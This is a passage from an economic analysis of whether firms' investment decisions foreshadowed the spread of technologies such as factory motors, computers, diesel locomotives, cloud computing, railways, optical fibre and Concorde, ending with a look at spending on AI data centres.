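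Horsepower also exaggerates how far electricity had spread. Unit drive often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive for the same machines, because each motor had to be large enough for its own machine's heaviest load. Part of the growth in horsepower after 1919 therefore reflects how owners arranged their motors. Counting factories avoids this problem. *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) uses state records of individual mills to show that the share of North Carolina cotton mills using electricity rose from 5% in 1905 to 83% in 1926.

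### Why the gains from electricity came late

Output per worker rose by about 10% in mills that electrified, compared with mills that did not. Damron also found that mills running entirely on electricity were considerably more productive than those that still used some steam or water power. The second comparison is between different mills, so the better-run ones may simply have converted more fully. But it fits the explanation David and Wright favour, that the large gains came from redesigning the factory layout. Without shafts, owners could arrange machines in the order the work passed through them. Few owners found it profitable to replace an old plant that still worked, so most of the gains came only when new plants were built.

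Cheaper power alone could not have produced the surge, since energy made up only about 0.5% to 3% of production costs. Two other changes around the First World War probably mattered more. The end of mass immigration from Europe made labour more expensive, and real hourly wages after 1920 were 50% to 70% higher than ten years earlier. Electricity also became easier to buy. Damron found that factories within 30 km of a hydropower plant were more likely to use electricity than those over 70 km away, while factories in between were no more likely to use it than the most distant ones. Devine reports that from about 1914 utilities had more generating capacity than all other industrial establishments combined.

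That date is about four years before the halfway point and five before productivity turned, so the utilities' building programme was the best-timed warning in this case. The utilities were builders, like today's cloud companies. An analyst who relied on their spending would still have been partly lucky with the timing, because nobody planning a power station in 1910 could have known that war would cut off immigration.

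Technical evidence came much earlier. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised reports from factories with electric drive, where output had often risen by 20% or 30%, or even more, with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. By 1904, 15 years ahead of the productivity figures, most observers correctly expected unit drive to take over nearly all large tools eventually, but they judged the timing poorly. One engineer was confident that even very small machines would soon have their own motors, yet in 1926 an engineer at General Electric still found it hard to choose between group and unit drive without knowing the details of the factory.

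Countries that electrified their factories later needed less time. Britain set up its Central Electricity Board in 1926 and built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933. David and Wright note that by the end of the 1930s, British manufacturers used electric power about as widely as American ones. Japan's factories, using borrowed technology, had gone further in switching to electric power than America's by 1930. A lead time measured in the first country to adopt a technology will therefore probably be too long for the countries that follow.

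### Did share prices foresee the computer?

Intel began selling the first microprocessor, a computer's central circuits on a single chip, in 1971, and the US stock market collapsed over the next few years. In *The IT Revolution and the Stock Market*, Greenwood and Jovanovic (1999) argue that the two events were connected, and that investors marked down established firms because their technologies had lost momentum or would give way to information technology (IT). The companies that would gain from computers were still small and private, or did not exist yet, so they could not offset the fall in the market.

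*Technology and the Stock Market* (Jovanovic, 2000) reports that the value of US listed companies fell from 113% of GDP in 1968 to 45% in 1974 and stayed there for ten years. By 1996 it had reached 132%, and companies that had been on the major exchanges in 1968 accounted for less than a fifth of the rise after 1981. If investors did foresee the computer, their lead time was 21 or 23 years, counting from 1974. US productivity growth picked up in about 1995, and about half of American workers used a computer at work by 1997.

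Jovanovic gives several reasons to believe this. Shares in industries that used IT heavily fell the most in 1973 and 1974. Households kept spending despite their losses, as they might if they expected higher incomes later. Shares in industries that used a lot of oil did no worse than others, which counts against the usual explanation that the jump in oil prices caused the fall. He adds that an oil shock should have hurt current earnings more than future ones, so share values would have held up better than the economy.

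The argument's weak point is how much investors could have known. *The Information-Technology Revolution and the Stock Market*, by Hobijn and Jovanovic (2001), holds that they saw the change coming in the early 1970s, but its working-paper version lists this foresight among the assumptions that produce the result. The timing is also a problem, because Greenwood and Jovanovic date the start of the decline to the late 1960s, before anyone could buy a microprocessor. High inflation and rising interest rates are an obvious alternative explanation, which Jovanovic's article does not discuss. Investors may also have sold IT-intensive shares most heavily because those shares were the most expensive to begin with.

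Even if Jovanovic is right, it is hard to see how anyone could have used the signal. A falling market does not show which technology is responsible, and an investor who guessed correctly in 1974 would have waited two decades for the productivity gains. Selling shares is also different from a firm deciding what to buy. The evidence doesn't support treating this as a case in which corporate investment led adoption.

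### The switch away from mainframes

Companies' own computer budgets gave a shorter and clearer signal in the early 1990s. Many large firms had kept their main records on mainframes, big central computers that staff reached through simple terminals. These firms began moving to client-server systems, in which desktop computers share the work with smaller central machines. The Los Angeles Times (1994) described the change at big companies across the country, including the aircraft maker Northrop, where a manager began planning a new system in late 1992. IBM, the leading mainframe maker, lost about $8 billion in 1993, much of it from restructuring costs.

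Measured from 1992, the lead time was about three years for the pick-up in productivity and five years for computer use to reach half of workers. Northrop was not an early adopter of computers, and firms had already been buying personal computers for a decade. As with unit drive, its decision came at a later stage, when firms changed the systems around which they organised work.

Northrop wanted a more efficient plant because demand for its products had slumped and competition had increased. Weak demand had made it harder to tell whether AI stopped a project in Tyler Perry's case, but it gave Northrop's managers a reason to adopt new technology. The pressure on the firm was therefore not a good reason to disregard its decision.

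Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, made the best-known use of computer spending as a signal. In 1996, official figures showed little improvement in productivity, although businesses were spending heavily on IT. *The AI Moment?* (Daly, 2026) recounts that Greenspan trusted the spending over the official figures. He also learned from executives that retailers were using software to hold less stock and trucking companies were using satellite positioning to make fewer empty trips. He concluded that the economy could grow faster without causing inflation, so the Federal Reserve had less need to raise interest rates.

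Statisticians later revised the figures and found that productivity had begun to accelerate before 1995. Greenspan's signal therefore came after the acceleration began but before the official statistics showed it. Such a signal is nearly as useful for setting interest rates as one that comes before the acceleration.

In this case, a technical demonstration would have given much earlier notice than investment did, but much less guidance about timing. The microprocessor was working in 1971, 24 years before productivity picked up. Anyone who predicted then that computers would transform offices was right, but had no way to tell whether it would happen in 1980 or 2000.

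### Diesel locomotives and the last orders for steam

The Baldwin Locomotive Works in Philadelphia recognized the value of electric motors in its factory early, but was slow to recognize the value of diesel locomotives. Devine recounts that its superintendent told fellow engineers in 1901 that he would have installed the motors even if they had used several times as much power. But Baldwin mainly made steam locomotives, and it continued to favor steam for main lines long after General Motors had begun selling diesels. It left the locomotive business in 1956.

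American railroads had used small diesels in freight yards since 1925, and a light diesel passenger train, the Burlington Zephyr, made a celebrated run from Denver to Chicago in 1934. Neither had to haul heavy freight over long distances, as big steam engines did. General Motors showed that a diesel could do this work by running a demonstration locomotive more than 80,000 miles on 20 railroads in 1939 and 1940. The Santa Fe railway ordered the freight model in 1940. It had an unusual reason to want diesels, because its lines crossed deserts where it had to bring in water for its steam engines by rail.

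Diesels outnumbered steam locomotives on US railroads by about 1952, twelve years after Santa Fe's order. A diesel could work more hours a day than a steam locomotive, so diesels probably reached half of all traffic a little earlier. Railroads saved on fuel, water and repairs from the first deliveries, but their productivity did not clearly turn upward in any single year.

Some of this lead is arithmetic. If a railroad replaces 4% of its locomotives each year and starts buying only diesels, diesels immediately make up all of its orders but take twelve and a half years to reach half of its fleet. For any long-lasting asset, a new technology's share of orders changes before its share of assets in use. Orders are therefore a leading indicator, even though each order is just the first recorded step of adoption.

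Railroads switching to diesel scrapped steam engines that had decades of work left. The New York Central retired the last of its Niagara-class engines in 1956, about ten years after buying them. Scrapping a working asset is strong evidence that a firm expects the replacement to be much cheaper to run.

Locomotive orders during the Second World War were a poor guide to the shift from steam to diesel. The US government restricted which companies could build freight diesels, so some railroads bought steam engines because they could not get diesels. The end of steam orders was a better indicator. The three big commercial builders delivered their last steam locomotives to US railroads in 1948 and 1949, about three years before diesels became the majority.

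The demonstration tour gave the same signal as Santa Fe's order, but months earlier. It was a very good test because the locomotive pulled customers' trains on their own track. The yard engines and the Zephyr had come years earlier, but they did easier work, which left doubt about whether diesels could handle freight. A demonstration was almost as informative as an order only when it closely resembled the work buyers needed done.

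### Coal plants that nobody built

In April 2006 the Texas utility TXU announced plans for 11 coal-fired generating units at a cost of about $10 billion. Ten months later, the private-equity firms that were buying TXU agreed to drop eight of them. Across the US, campaigners counted 59 proposed coal plants that developers cancelled or shelved in 2007.

Coal generated almost half of US electricity in 2007. By 2016 its share had fallen to about 30%, and natural gas had overtaken it with 34%. If we take the year gas passed coal as the halfway point, the cancellations came nine years ahead, which makes them look like an excellent signal.

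But developers usually dropped coal plants because of rising construction costs, local opposition and the expectation that the government would soon charge for carbon emissions, not because gas was about to become cheap. Natural gas was expensive in 2007, and that had been one of the main arguments for building coal plants. TXU's buyers wanted to win over environmental groups and regulators. Kansas refused a permit for two new units because of their carbon dioxide. Congress never passed the national carbon price that developers had expected.

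Coal declined largely because of shale gas, which drillers extract by forcing water, sand and chemicals into rock to crack it. The main US gas price averaged nearly $9 per million British thermal units in 2008 and about $4 in 2009. The recession caused some of that fall, but growing shale output then kept gas cheap for years. Anyone who predicted in 2007 that coal would lose its lead was right, but mostly for the wrong reason. Those who expected wind turbines to replace most of coal's lost output were also wrong about the replacement.

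Much of the capacity needed to replace the cancelled plants already existed. Power companies had built around 200 gigawatts of gas plants in the first half of the 2000s, then left many of them idle much of the time because gas was too expensive. When gas became cheap, they ran these plants more. In this case, investment in the new technology came before the cancellations in the old one. Some of the cancelled plants needed no replacement, since Americans bought about as much electricity in 2016 as in 2007.

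Some developers went ahead with their plants. A group of local utilities opened the large Prairie State coal plant in Illinois in 2012, after gas had become cheap. A company halfway through construction may finish a plant it would no longer start, so completions reflect decisions made five years earlier more than current expectations.

In this case, a technical demonstration could have given an earlier warning than the cancellations did, and pointed to the right cause. By the late 1990s, about a decade before the gas price fell, Mitchell Energy had shown that it could extract gas from the Barnett Shale in Texas at a reasonable cost. But an analyst at the time would still have had to pick out Mitchell's method from many other promising energy technologies and guess that it would work in other states.

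### Cloud computing and the servers firms stopped buying

Amazon began renting out storage and computing power over the internet in 2006. Customers no longer had to buy servers, wait for delivery and find room for them, and they could stop paying at any time. Small start-ups were among the first to use the service. Netflix, which became the best-known larger customer, decided to move its systems to Amazon after a database failure in August 2008 stopped it from shipping DVDs for three days. It closed the last of the data centres behind its streaming service in January 2016.

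Synergy Research Group estimates that in 2019 companies worldwide spent more on cloud infrastructure (about $97 billion) than on hardware and software for their own data centres (about $93 billion) for the first time. If 2019 counts as the halfway point in cloud adoption, Netflix's decision to move to the cloud came 11 years before it. The halfway point is later when measured by the share of firms that buy cloud services. In the European Union, only 45% of firms with at least ten employees did so in 2023.

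Prices moved sooner, with Google, Amazon and Microsoft announcing large cuts within a week of one another in March 2014, about six years after Netflix's decision. Official measures showed no matching jump in US productivity, which grew slowly for most of the 2010s. Cloud computing may have made some firms more productive without a visible effect on the total, but the dates do not support the claim that investment decisions anticipated productivity gains.

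When companies began renting servers instead of buying them, the change was hard to see from outside. Total server sales did not collapse, because Amazon and its rivals were buying machines to rent out. An analyst would have needed a company's cloud bill or the closing date of its data centre to tell whether it had switched to renting or cut back on computing. Few companies published that information.

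A firm that rents a server is already using the cloud, so these decisions could only predict adoption by other firms. A technical demonstration would have predicted this at least as well, and Amazon's product provided one, since anyone with a credit card could test it in 2006. Netflix's move added a different kind of evidence because the company spent more than seven years rebuilding its software to suit the cloud. This was a heavy commitment, even though Netflix had bought no building and could cancel the rental at short notice.

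### Lead times in the five cases

Each lead in the table starts from a decision that looks important in hindsight. Starting from the first factory motor in 1883 instead of the Columbia mill would add ten years to the first lead. The third lead depends on an explanation of the stock market that few of the facts can confirm.

| Case and signal | New technology shown to work | Halfway point | Productivity or prices moved | Lead to halfway point | Lead to productivity or prices |
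|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory motors: Columbia mill, 1893 | 1883 | About 1918 | After 1919 | 25 years | 26 years |
| Factory motors: utilities overtake factories' own generation, about 1914 | 1883 | About 1918 | After 1919 | 4 years | 5 years |
| Computers: share prices fall, 1974 | 1971 | 1997 | About 1995 | 23 years, if connected | 21 years, if connected |
| Computers: Northrop plans a new system, 1992 | 1971 | 1997 | About 1995 | 5 years | 3 years |
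| Diesels: Santa Fe's freight order, 1940 | 1939–40 | About 1952 | No clear date | 12 years | None shown |
| Diesels: last commercial steam deliveries, 1949 | 1939–40 | About 1952 | No clear date | 3 years | None shown |
| Coal: plants cancelled, 2007 | Late 1990s (shale gas) | 2016 | 2009 (gas price) | 9 years | 2 years, by coincidence |
| Cloud: Netflix decides to move, 2008 | 2006 | 2019 | 2014 (cloud prices) | 11 years | 6 years |

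The earliest signals came from firms with unusual problems, such as a mill that could not connect its machines to the river or a railroad without water, so they were a poor guide to when ordinary firms would follow. Signals that came three to five years ahead were more useful for timing. They came from utilities building on a large scale or from users changing equipment central to their business, and both decisions were expensive to reverse. When railroads gave up steam and companies replaced mainframes, they cut the old technology as they ordered the new one, so an outsider could see both that change was coming and what would cause it. Coal developers cancelled projects without matching orders for a new technology, which made the cause easier to misread. Factory owners bought motors for decades but kept their steam engines, and productivity surged only in the decade when they gave those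 engines up.

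## Past false alarms and missed signals

Firms that invested early in factory motors, diesel locomotives and cloud computing look far-sighted because all three came into wide use. Other large investments misled anyone who treated them as forecasts, because the technology never spread, spread decades later than the spending implied, or spread on time but needed far less capacity than firms had built. Firms have also made the opposite error and kept investing in something that a new technology was about to replace.

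Whether an investment counts as a false alarm depends on what the analyst was trying to forecast. Someone who took a cable network in 1999 as a sign that internet use would grow was right, but someone who bought shares in it probably lost money, even though the internet was spreading quickly.

### Britain's railway mania of the 1840s

British railway companies needed Parliament's permission to take land from unwilling owners, so the mileage Parliament approved each year is a good record of serious plans. The table combines figures from two papers by the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010) and *The Railway Mania* (2012).

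| Year | Miles approved | Miles in service | Annual revenue per mile in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1844 | 805 | 2,240 | £3,280 |
| 1845 | 2,700 | 2,536 | £3,470 |
| 1846 | 4,538 | 3,142 | £3,300 |
| 1847 | 1,354 | 3,945 | £2,870 |
| 1850 | 8 | 6,621 | £2,080 |

Railway revenue was £6 million in 1845. Odlyzko infers that investors were counting on about £60 million by 1850 or 1852, given the size of the network they had in mind and the profits they hoped for. Revenue in 1852 was £15 million. It eventually passed £60 million and reached £109 million by 1905.

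Promoters typically told investors that a new railway line would cost £20,000 a mile to build and earn £2,000 a mile each year before running expenses, or 10% of the cost. Construction usually cost 50% to 100% more than promoters had said, and the new lines earned only about £1,000 to £1,500 a mile, or 2.5% to 5% of their actual cost. An index of railway shares fell by 64% between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849.

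Investment in railways correctly indicated that they would spread, and the mileage in service tripled between 1844 and 1851. But enthusiasts expected 20,000 to 30,000 miles by about 1850, and the network didn't reach its final size of about 24,000 miles until the early 1920s, about 70 years later.

Investors in the railway boom of the 1840s had a precedent for their optimism. A boom about half as large in the mid-1830s had also ended with share prices falling, but a few years later the lines were making good money. Railway revenue had grown about tenfold in roughly six years. Forecasters in the 1830s had estimated each line's revenue very accurately from the existing traffic on roads and canals, but the same method failed badly in the 1840s.

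Simple arithmetic would have been a better guide to railway growth than the earlier boom. Railway revenue in 1845 was already more than 1% of British GDP, so another tenfold increase would have taken it above 10%. Even in 1905 it was only 6%.

Spending also stayed high long after investors had lost hope. Railway companies invested more in 1850 than in any year before 1845, because finishing a half-built line would bring in a little money and abandoning it would bring in none. An analyst who looked only at spending would have thought investors were still confident. Approvals for new lines had collapsed by then, so they were the better signal.

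Odlyzko and two other historians of bubbles were unenthusiastic when Harford (2025) asked them, for *Are bubbles good, actually?*, about the argument sometimes made in defence of the railway mania, that it gave Britain its railways.

### Optical fibre and the 100-day doubling

Between about 1996 and 2001, telecoms companies laid huge amounts of optical fibre because they believed internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* (2003) traces the claim to a February 1997 WorldCom press release and an April 1998 US Department of Commerce report, which relied partly on WorldCom's data. Doubling every 100 days would mean traffic grew about 12.5-fold a year (2^(365/100)).

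Traffic may have grown that fast in 1995 and 1996, when the World Wide Web was taking off. After that, Odlyzko estimates, it roughly doubled each year. By 1998 WorldCom's figures seem to have measured the capacity of its network rather than the traffic on it. If so, carriers were expanding their networks in response to growth in network capacity.

Odlyzko's *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth* compares US supply and demand over the four years from the end of 1997. The first row of the table shows what the 100-day claim would have implied over that period.

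| United States, end of 1997 to end of 2001 | Growth |
|---|---|
| Internet traffic, if it had doubled every 100 days | About 25,000 times |
| Internet traffic, as Odlyzko estimated it | About 16 times |
| Demand for long-distance capacity of all kinds | About 4 times |
| Miles of long-distance fibre | 5 times |
| Data that one fibre could carry | 100 times |
| Total potential capacity | 500 times |

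Total demand grew much less than internet traffic because the internet was still a small part of the network. At the end of 1997 it used 10% of long-distance bandwidth. Private data lines used 45% and were growing by 40% a year, and telephone calls used the other 45% and were growing by 10% a year. Over four years, that gives:

0.10 × 2⁴ + 0.45 × 1.4⁴ + 0.45 × 1.1⁴ = 1.6 + 1.7 + 0.7 = 4.0

The shares and growth rates came from a 1998 paper by Odlyzko and a colleague, so carriers could have done the same calculation before most of the fibre was laid.

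Carriers laid five times as much fibre to meet four times the demand, which alone would have been a small mistake. Most of the excess capacity came from new equipment that sent many colours of light down the same fibre, letting each one carry about 100 times as much data. The internet spread on time but needed far fewer fibres than planned.

Even a company with a realistic forecast could fail. Odlyzko (2023) points out in *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble* that Global Crossing, which laid cables under the Atlantic, correctly planned on traffic doubling every year. But it wrongly assumed that rivals would struggle to get the special fibre, ships and permits. Many of those rivals entered the market because they believed that traffic was doubling every 100 days.

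### How much fibre was in use after the crash

*Everyone's wondering if, and when, the AI bubble will pop* (Smith, 2025) repeats, without a source, the popular figure that 85% to 95% of the fibre laid in the 1990s was still unused four years after the crash. Estimates made at the time vary widely, partly because they measure different things. The estimates below come from Laser Focus World and from *Is too much fiber not enough?* (Hardy, 2002).

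| Estimate | What it measures | Share in use |
|---|---|---|
| Merrill Lynch, 2001 | Carriers' fibres with equipment sending light through them | 35% |
| Merrill Lynch, 2002 | Average use of the capacity that was switched on | 10.7% |
| TeleGeography, about 2002 | Fibres carrying traffic | 10% |
| TeleGeography, about 2002 | Channels switched on in those fibres | 10% |

Multiplying TeleGeography's two figures suggests that carriers had switched on about 1% of what the fibre could have carried, but this exaggerates the waste. Laying many spare fibres at once makes sense because glass is cheap compared with digging a trench. Data networks also need room for sudden peaks. Odlyzko (2003) found in *Data Networks are Lightly Utilized, and will Stay that Way* that internet backbones normally run at 10% to 15% of capacity. By that standard, the equipment switched on was fairly busy, and most of the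 excess was in fibres that nobody had connected.

Fibre makers used the same data to predict a shortage. Hardy describes how one supplier, OFS Fitel, multiplied the 10.7% average by ten to allow for peaks, got 107%, and concluded that carriers would run out of capacity by the winter. The president of the industry's trade association warned that some people would pick up the phone and get no dial tone. Merrill Lynch thought the multiplier for peaks was closer to five or six, which gives about 60%.

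Prices were a better guide than either calculation. Light Reading reported that the cost of leasing long-distance capacity had fallen by an average of 70% in two years. That was evidence against a coming shortage, although better equipment accounts for some of the fall. According to Communications of the ACM, the bust then lasted most of a decade, during which companies laid comparatively little new fibre.

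From talking to people in the industry, Odlyzko got the impression that much of the fibre laid around 2000 never carried any traffic, because better fibre came on the market. Carriers did use some of the empty pipes they had buried beside it. If he is right, the common claim that demand eventually caught up is much less true of the fibre than of the trenches it was laid in.

### Airline orders for supersonic airliners

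In December 1972 a member of Parliament asked the British government how many Concordes it had sold. The answer, in Hansard (1972), lists commitments of very different strength, whose outcomes are now known.

| Commitment in December 1972 | Aircraft | Aircraft bought |
|---|---|---|
| Firm orders from BOAC and Air France | 9 | 9 |
| Preliminary purchase agreement with China's national airline | 3 | 0 |
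| Letter of intent from Iran Air, including one option | 3 | 0 |
| Options held by 12 other airlines | 48 | 0 |

Only the two airlines with firm orders bought Concordes, and both belonged to the governments paying for the aircraft. Their orders were therefore better evidence of government policy than of passenger demand. Other airlines held options, which were non-binding according to Heritage Concorde, and an airline that feared a rival might get the aircraft first had good reason to reserve a few.

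Pan Am dropped Concorde on 31 January 1973, and TWA did so at about the same time. Time reported that the manufacturers were asking $46 million for a Concorde, compared with $25 million for a Boeing 747 that carried 375 passengers. Concorde carried about 100, so each seat cost roughly seven times as much. A Concorde could make more trips in a week, but not seven times as many. The crash of a Soviet supersonic airliner and the rise in oil prices, which later accounts often blame, both came after Pan Am had left, so they can explain only the later cancellations.

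Concorde's manufacturers needed to sell at least 150 aircraft to break even. *Concorde History* reports that Britain and France spent £654 million building 16 production aircraft and recovered £278 million. They gave up the five unsold aircraft for one franc or one pound each. The United States lost less because it stopped sooner. Airlines had ordered 122 American supersonic airliners when the Senate rejected further funding in December 1970, according to HistoryLink, and Boeing never finished one.

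Orders for Concorde suggested that supersonic travel would spread, but most could be cancelled at little expense. An analyst who excluded those would have correctly forecast sales of nine aircraft to two state-owned customers.

### Electric cars

In 2021 General Motors (GM) planned to spend $35 billion on electric and driverless vehicles by 2025, and Ford planned to spend at least $30 billion on electric ones. GM wanted to be able to build a million electric cars a year in North America by the end of 2025. It delivered 66,501 in the United States in the third quarter of 2025, an annual rate of about 266,000. *The electric car slows down, GM closes battery factories* (Williams, 2026) reports that GM delivered about 25,500 in the same quarter a year later. The drop exaggerates the trend because buyers had rushed to get a federal tax credit before it ended on 30 September 2025.

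Both carmakers have since written off much of the money. Autohaus' *Schlechtes E-Auto-Geschäft*, a German trade report, puts GM's charge for cutting electric-car and battery production at $6 billion. Ford's charge was nearly $20 billion, according to Campbell (2025), in *'The Operating Reality Has Changed'*, an opinion piece that blames the end of government mandates. Write-downs like these are accurate but late, since sales figures already showed that demand had fallen short by the time Ford took its charge.

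Toyota, Nissan and Honda made the opposite mistake in China, where electric cars, including plug-in hybrids, made up nearly half of new car sales in 2024. They have lost sales to Chinese brands because they were slow to switch, according to International Business Times' *Toyota, Nissan and Honda Suffer Steep China Sales Declines* (2026). Over the same years, a forecast of electric car adoption based on carmakers' spending would have been too high for the United States if it used GM's and too low for China if it used the Japanese companies'.

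Much of the difference comes from government policy. American carmakers in 2021 expected strict emissions rules and generous subsidies to last, just as coal developers in 2007 expected a price on carbon. Their investment was based partly on predictions of what politicians would do, and they had no special knowledge of that. The US investment counts as a false alarm over a five-year window, but nobody can score it over a ten-year window until 2031.

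### Driverless cars and parking garages

Between 2016 and 2019, many people expected driverless cars to empty the parking garages of American cities. A driverless taxi can drop off one passenger and leave to collect another, so it does not need to park near the office. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2017) reported that downtown garages might disappear. CoreNet Global (2018), an association of corporate property managers, surveyed 500 of them, who expected driverless cars to become prevalent between 2025 and 2034.

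*Autonomous Vehicles Expected to Fundamentally Reshape U.S. Office Market by 2030*, from the property broker CBRE, advised owners to replace parking lots and garages with shops and other attractions. But most office developers CBRE surveyed that year were unwilling to build smaller garages or to pay extra for garages they could later convert to other uses, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Self-driving cars are coming, but developers aren't reducing parking yet, survey finds* (2018). CBRE's head of office research expected demand for office parking to stay strong for at least five years.

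The developers were right about those five years, and spending on garages, unlike talk about them, did not give a false alarm. By 2023 driverless taxis were carrying passengers in only a few US cities, and most people still drove to work.

But the developers' decisions are weaker evidence about the long run than this suggests. FMLink's *How will a rise in ride sharing and autonomous vehicles affect your parking facilities* reports that a convertible garage in Houston cost 17% more than an ordinary one. Suppose an ordinary garage costs 100 and a convertible one 117, and that converting it would save the owner 60 if driverless cars made the garage useless. If that might happen almost immediately, the extra 17 is worth paying when the chance is above 28% (17 / 60). If it might happen in 15 years, and the developer discounts future money at 7% a year, the saving is worth about 22 today, so the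 chance has to be above 78%.

CBRE found that investors who planned to sell within ten years were generally unwilling to pay for convertible garages. A developer could therefore think that driverless cars would probably make an ordinary garage useless by 2033 and still build one. Realcomm's *Technology and Autonomous Vehicles Impacting Office Market Trends* reports that nearly 60% of the people CBRE surveyed thought driverless cars were unlikely to be commonplace within five years. This is consistent with the investors' reluctance, but it doesn't show what respondents expected after those five years.

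An analyst looking for signs of driverless cars in new buildings could also have been misled by smaller parking garages. Connect CRE reports that new offices had been getting less parking for their size since 2000 in 14 of the 15 largest US and Canadian markets, long before driverless taxis were available to the public. Cities such as Buffalo, Miami and Seattle were relaxing their minimum parking requirements for new buildings, and a smaller garage in 2018 most likely reflected those changes.

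Driverless taxis have spread to more cities since then, but nobody appears to have published figures on how garage construction has changed in the places where they operate. The available evidence concerns the taxis' own need for space. *Are autonomous vehicles and San Francisco development on a collision course?* (Eskenazi, 2026) describes fleets parked on central San Francisco lots that could hold housing. *The Robotaxi Curb Dilemma* (Hubbard, 2026) reports on a simulation of 1,700 driverless taxis in the city, in which the taxis drove more miles if they were not allowed to wait at the kerb between rides.

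Driverless taxis still need parking, though probably much less of it. In a simulation, each taxi made 40 trips a day, while a commuter's car typically makes two and spends the working day in a garage. Garages would lose customers only if commuters switched to the taxis in large numbers. To measure the effect on parking, an analyst could compare the parking spaces in new building permits in San Francisco and Phoenix with those in similar cities that have no driverless taxis. A fall in San Francisco alone would be weak evidence, because the city abolished its minimum parking requirements in 2018 and many of its offices emptied during the pandemic.

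The forecasts for 2030 and 2034 could still come true. Driverless taxis are now a working business, so a developer planning a garage today has much better evidence than one did in 2018. A cut in parking would therefore be a stronger signal now than it was then.

### New York's piers

Container shipping began in New York's harbour in 1956, when a converted tanker left Newark for Houston with 58 metal boxes on its deck. Until then, dockworkers had loaded most cargo piece by piece from piers like those that lined Manhattan and Brooklyn. Containers needed cranes, wide yards and easy truck access, which the old piers had no room for.

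New York City kept building and repairing conventional piers. Pier 40, a huge terminal for the Holland America Line on Manhattan's west side, opened in the early 1960s. At about the same time, the Port Authority, a separate agency run by New York and New Jersey, opened a container terminal in Elizabeth, New Jersey. Levinson's *Container Shipping and the Decline of New York* recounts how city officials fought hard to keep the shipping lines, but the lines moved to New Jersey and the city's economy suffered badly.

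Anyone who took the city's spending as a forecast would have expected conventional cargo to last for decades. The spending was misleading partly because the city had reasons to build that had little to do with expected traffic. Many voters depended on dock work, and a pier in New Jersey would not have helped them. The Port Authority, by contrast, could invest on whichever side of the harbour suited the ships.

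The two public bodies had much the same information and made opposite bets. An analyst who looked at both would have found at least a warning in the New Jersey terminal. Spending on an old technology is weak evidence that it will last if someone else nearby is spending heavily on its replacement.

Virginia Postrel's *The Container That Changed the World* quotes Levinson as saying that nearly everyone involved with containers misjudged them at some point, so it would be unfair to single out the city's officials. In Britain, the small-town port of Felixstowe ended up with 40% of the country's container traffic while London and Liverpool declined.

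### How often such signals misled

In eight cases, the firms or public bodies that would build or use a new technology invested heavily in it. Four turned out well: factory motors, diesel locomotives, cloud computing and the switch away from mainframes. The other four are in the table. It leaves out the fall in share prices in the 1970s, because selling shares is not corporate investment, and the cancelled coal plants, because their developers were not investing in anything new.

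| Investment | Did the technology spread? | Was there enough use, on time, to justify the spending? | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railways, 1840s | Yes | No | Expected decades of growth in a few years |
| Optical fibre, 1996–2001 | Yes | No | Needed far fewer fibres than planned |
| Supersonic airliners | No | No | Each seat cost too much |
| US electric cars since 2021 | Undecided | Not so far | Relied on policies that ended |

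Investment was a misleading indicator of whether the technology would spread in one of the eight cases, or two if electric cars fail in the United States. It was a misleading indicator of timing or scale in four. If the cases were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate on spread would run from almost zero to 53% with one misleading case, or from 3% to 65% with two. For timing or scale, it would run from about 16% to 84%.

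A reasonable estimate is that investors misjudge timing or scale in about half of large investment waves, and misjudge whether the technology will spread at all in perhaps one in five. Both numbers could easily be off by a factor of two, and the eight cases are far from a random sample.

People remember investment booms because of how they ended. Britain had three railway booms within about 30 years, and people usually cite the one in the 1840s, which ruined many middle-class families. Historians seldom mention the 1830s boom, which paid off. The 1860s boom added about as much track as the 1840s boom but is little known, according to *The railway mania of the 1860s* (Odlyzko, 2022). Adding the 1830s as a success and the 1860s, which also ended in a crash, as a failure would make the score five wrong out of ten, and the share would stay at half only because the two cancel out.

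Half of these signals were wrong, but the false-alarm rate is a different measure, the share of failed technologies that attracted heavy investment. Calculating it requires a count of failures that attracted little investment, and famous cases include almost none. Supersonic airliners are the only new technology in the table that clearly failed to spread, and they attracted heavy investment, so the false-alarm rate would be one out of one, or 100%. If an analyst found 19 other technologies that failed with little investment, the rate would be 5%.

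Both false-alarm rates are arithmetically correct, and they differ only because of how hard the analyst looked for obscure failures. The likelihood ratio is therefore just as uncertain. At a hit rate of 70%, the first rate gives a ratio of 0.7, which makes investment weak evidence against diffusion, and the second gives 14, which makes it strong evidence for diffusion.

Missed signals are just as hard to count. New York's piers are well known because the ships left. Few people write about the many cities that repaired an old pier, bridge or bus station and kept using it for another 40 years. Continued investment in an old technology is usually right because most old technologies last longer than their critics expect, but there is no list of cases to show how often.

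As with the call centres, the list of technologies would have to predate the outcomes. For example, an analyst could take every technology that a trade magazine called promising in 1990 and check whether those that had attracted large investment commitments by 1995 were more likely than the rest to have spread by 2005.

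## Reading the spending on AI data centres

A handful of cloud companies are spending heavily on AI data centres, and nobody knows how the investment will turn out. Investors in the railway and fibre booms correctly expected the technology to spread but misjudged how much capacity people would need, and when. The same could be true of investors in data centres.

### What the builders expect

A company builds a data centre because it expects demand for computing. Some of that demand comes from people and firms using AI, which is diffusion. The rest comes from training new models, research, and ordinary cloud services such as storing a retailer's records. A company could double its spending to train a better model without gaining any customers.

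Companies rarely break down their data-centre spending by purpose. Directions on Microsoft (2025) reports that about half of Microsoft's capital spending in the third quarter of 2025 went on processors and other computing equipment, which served cloud customers, Microsoft's own products, research and the replacement of old servers. Alphabet gives the development of frontier AI priority for computing power over Search, YouTube and cloud customers, according to *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, a Chinese transcript of its July earnings call. Part of Alphabet's spending therefore reflects its hopes for the next model more than existing customer orders.

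*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) points out two further problems with the published totals. They include spending unrelated to AI, which makes them too high. But cloud companies lease a growing share of their data centres, so the totals may increasingly understate how much capacity the companies are adding.

### Three totals that cover different things

| Period | Companies | Leases | Capital spending |
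|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | Left out | $412 billion |
| July to September 2026 | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft | Finance leases included | $210 billion |
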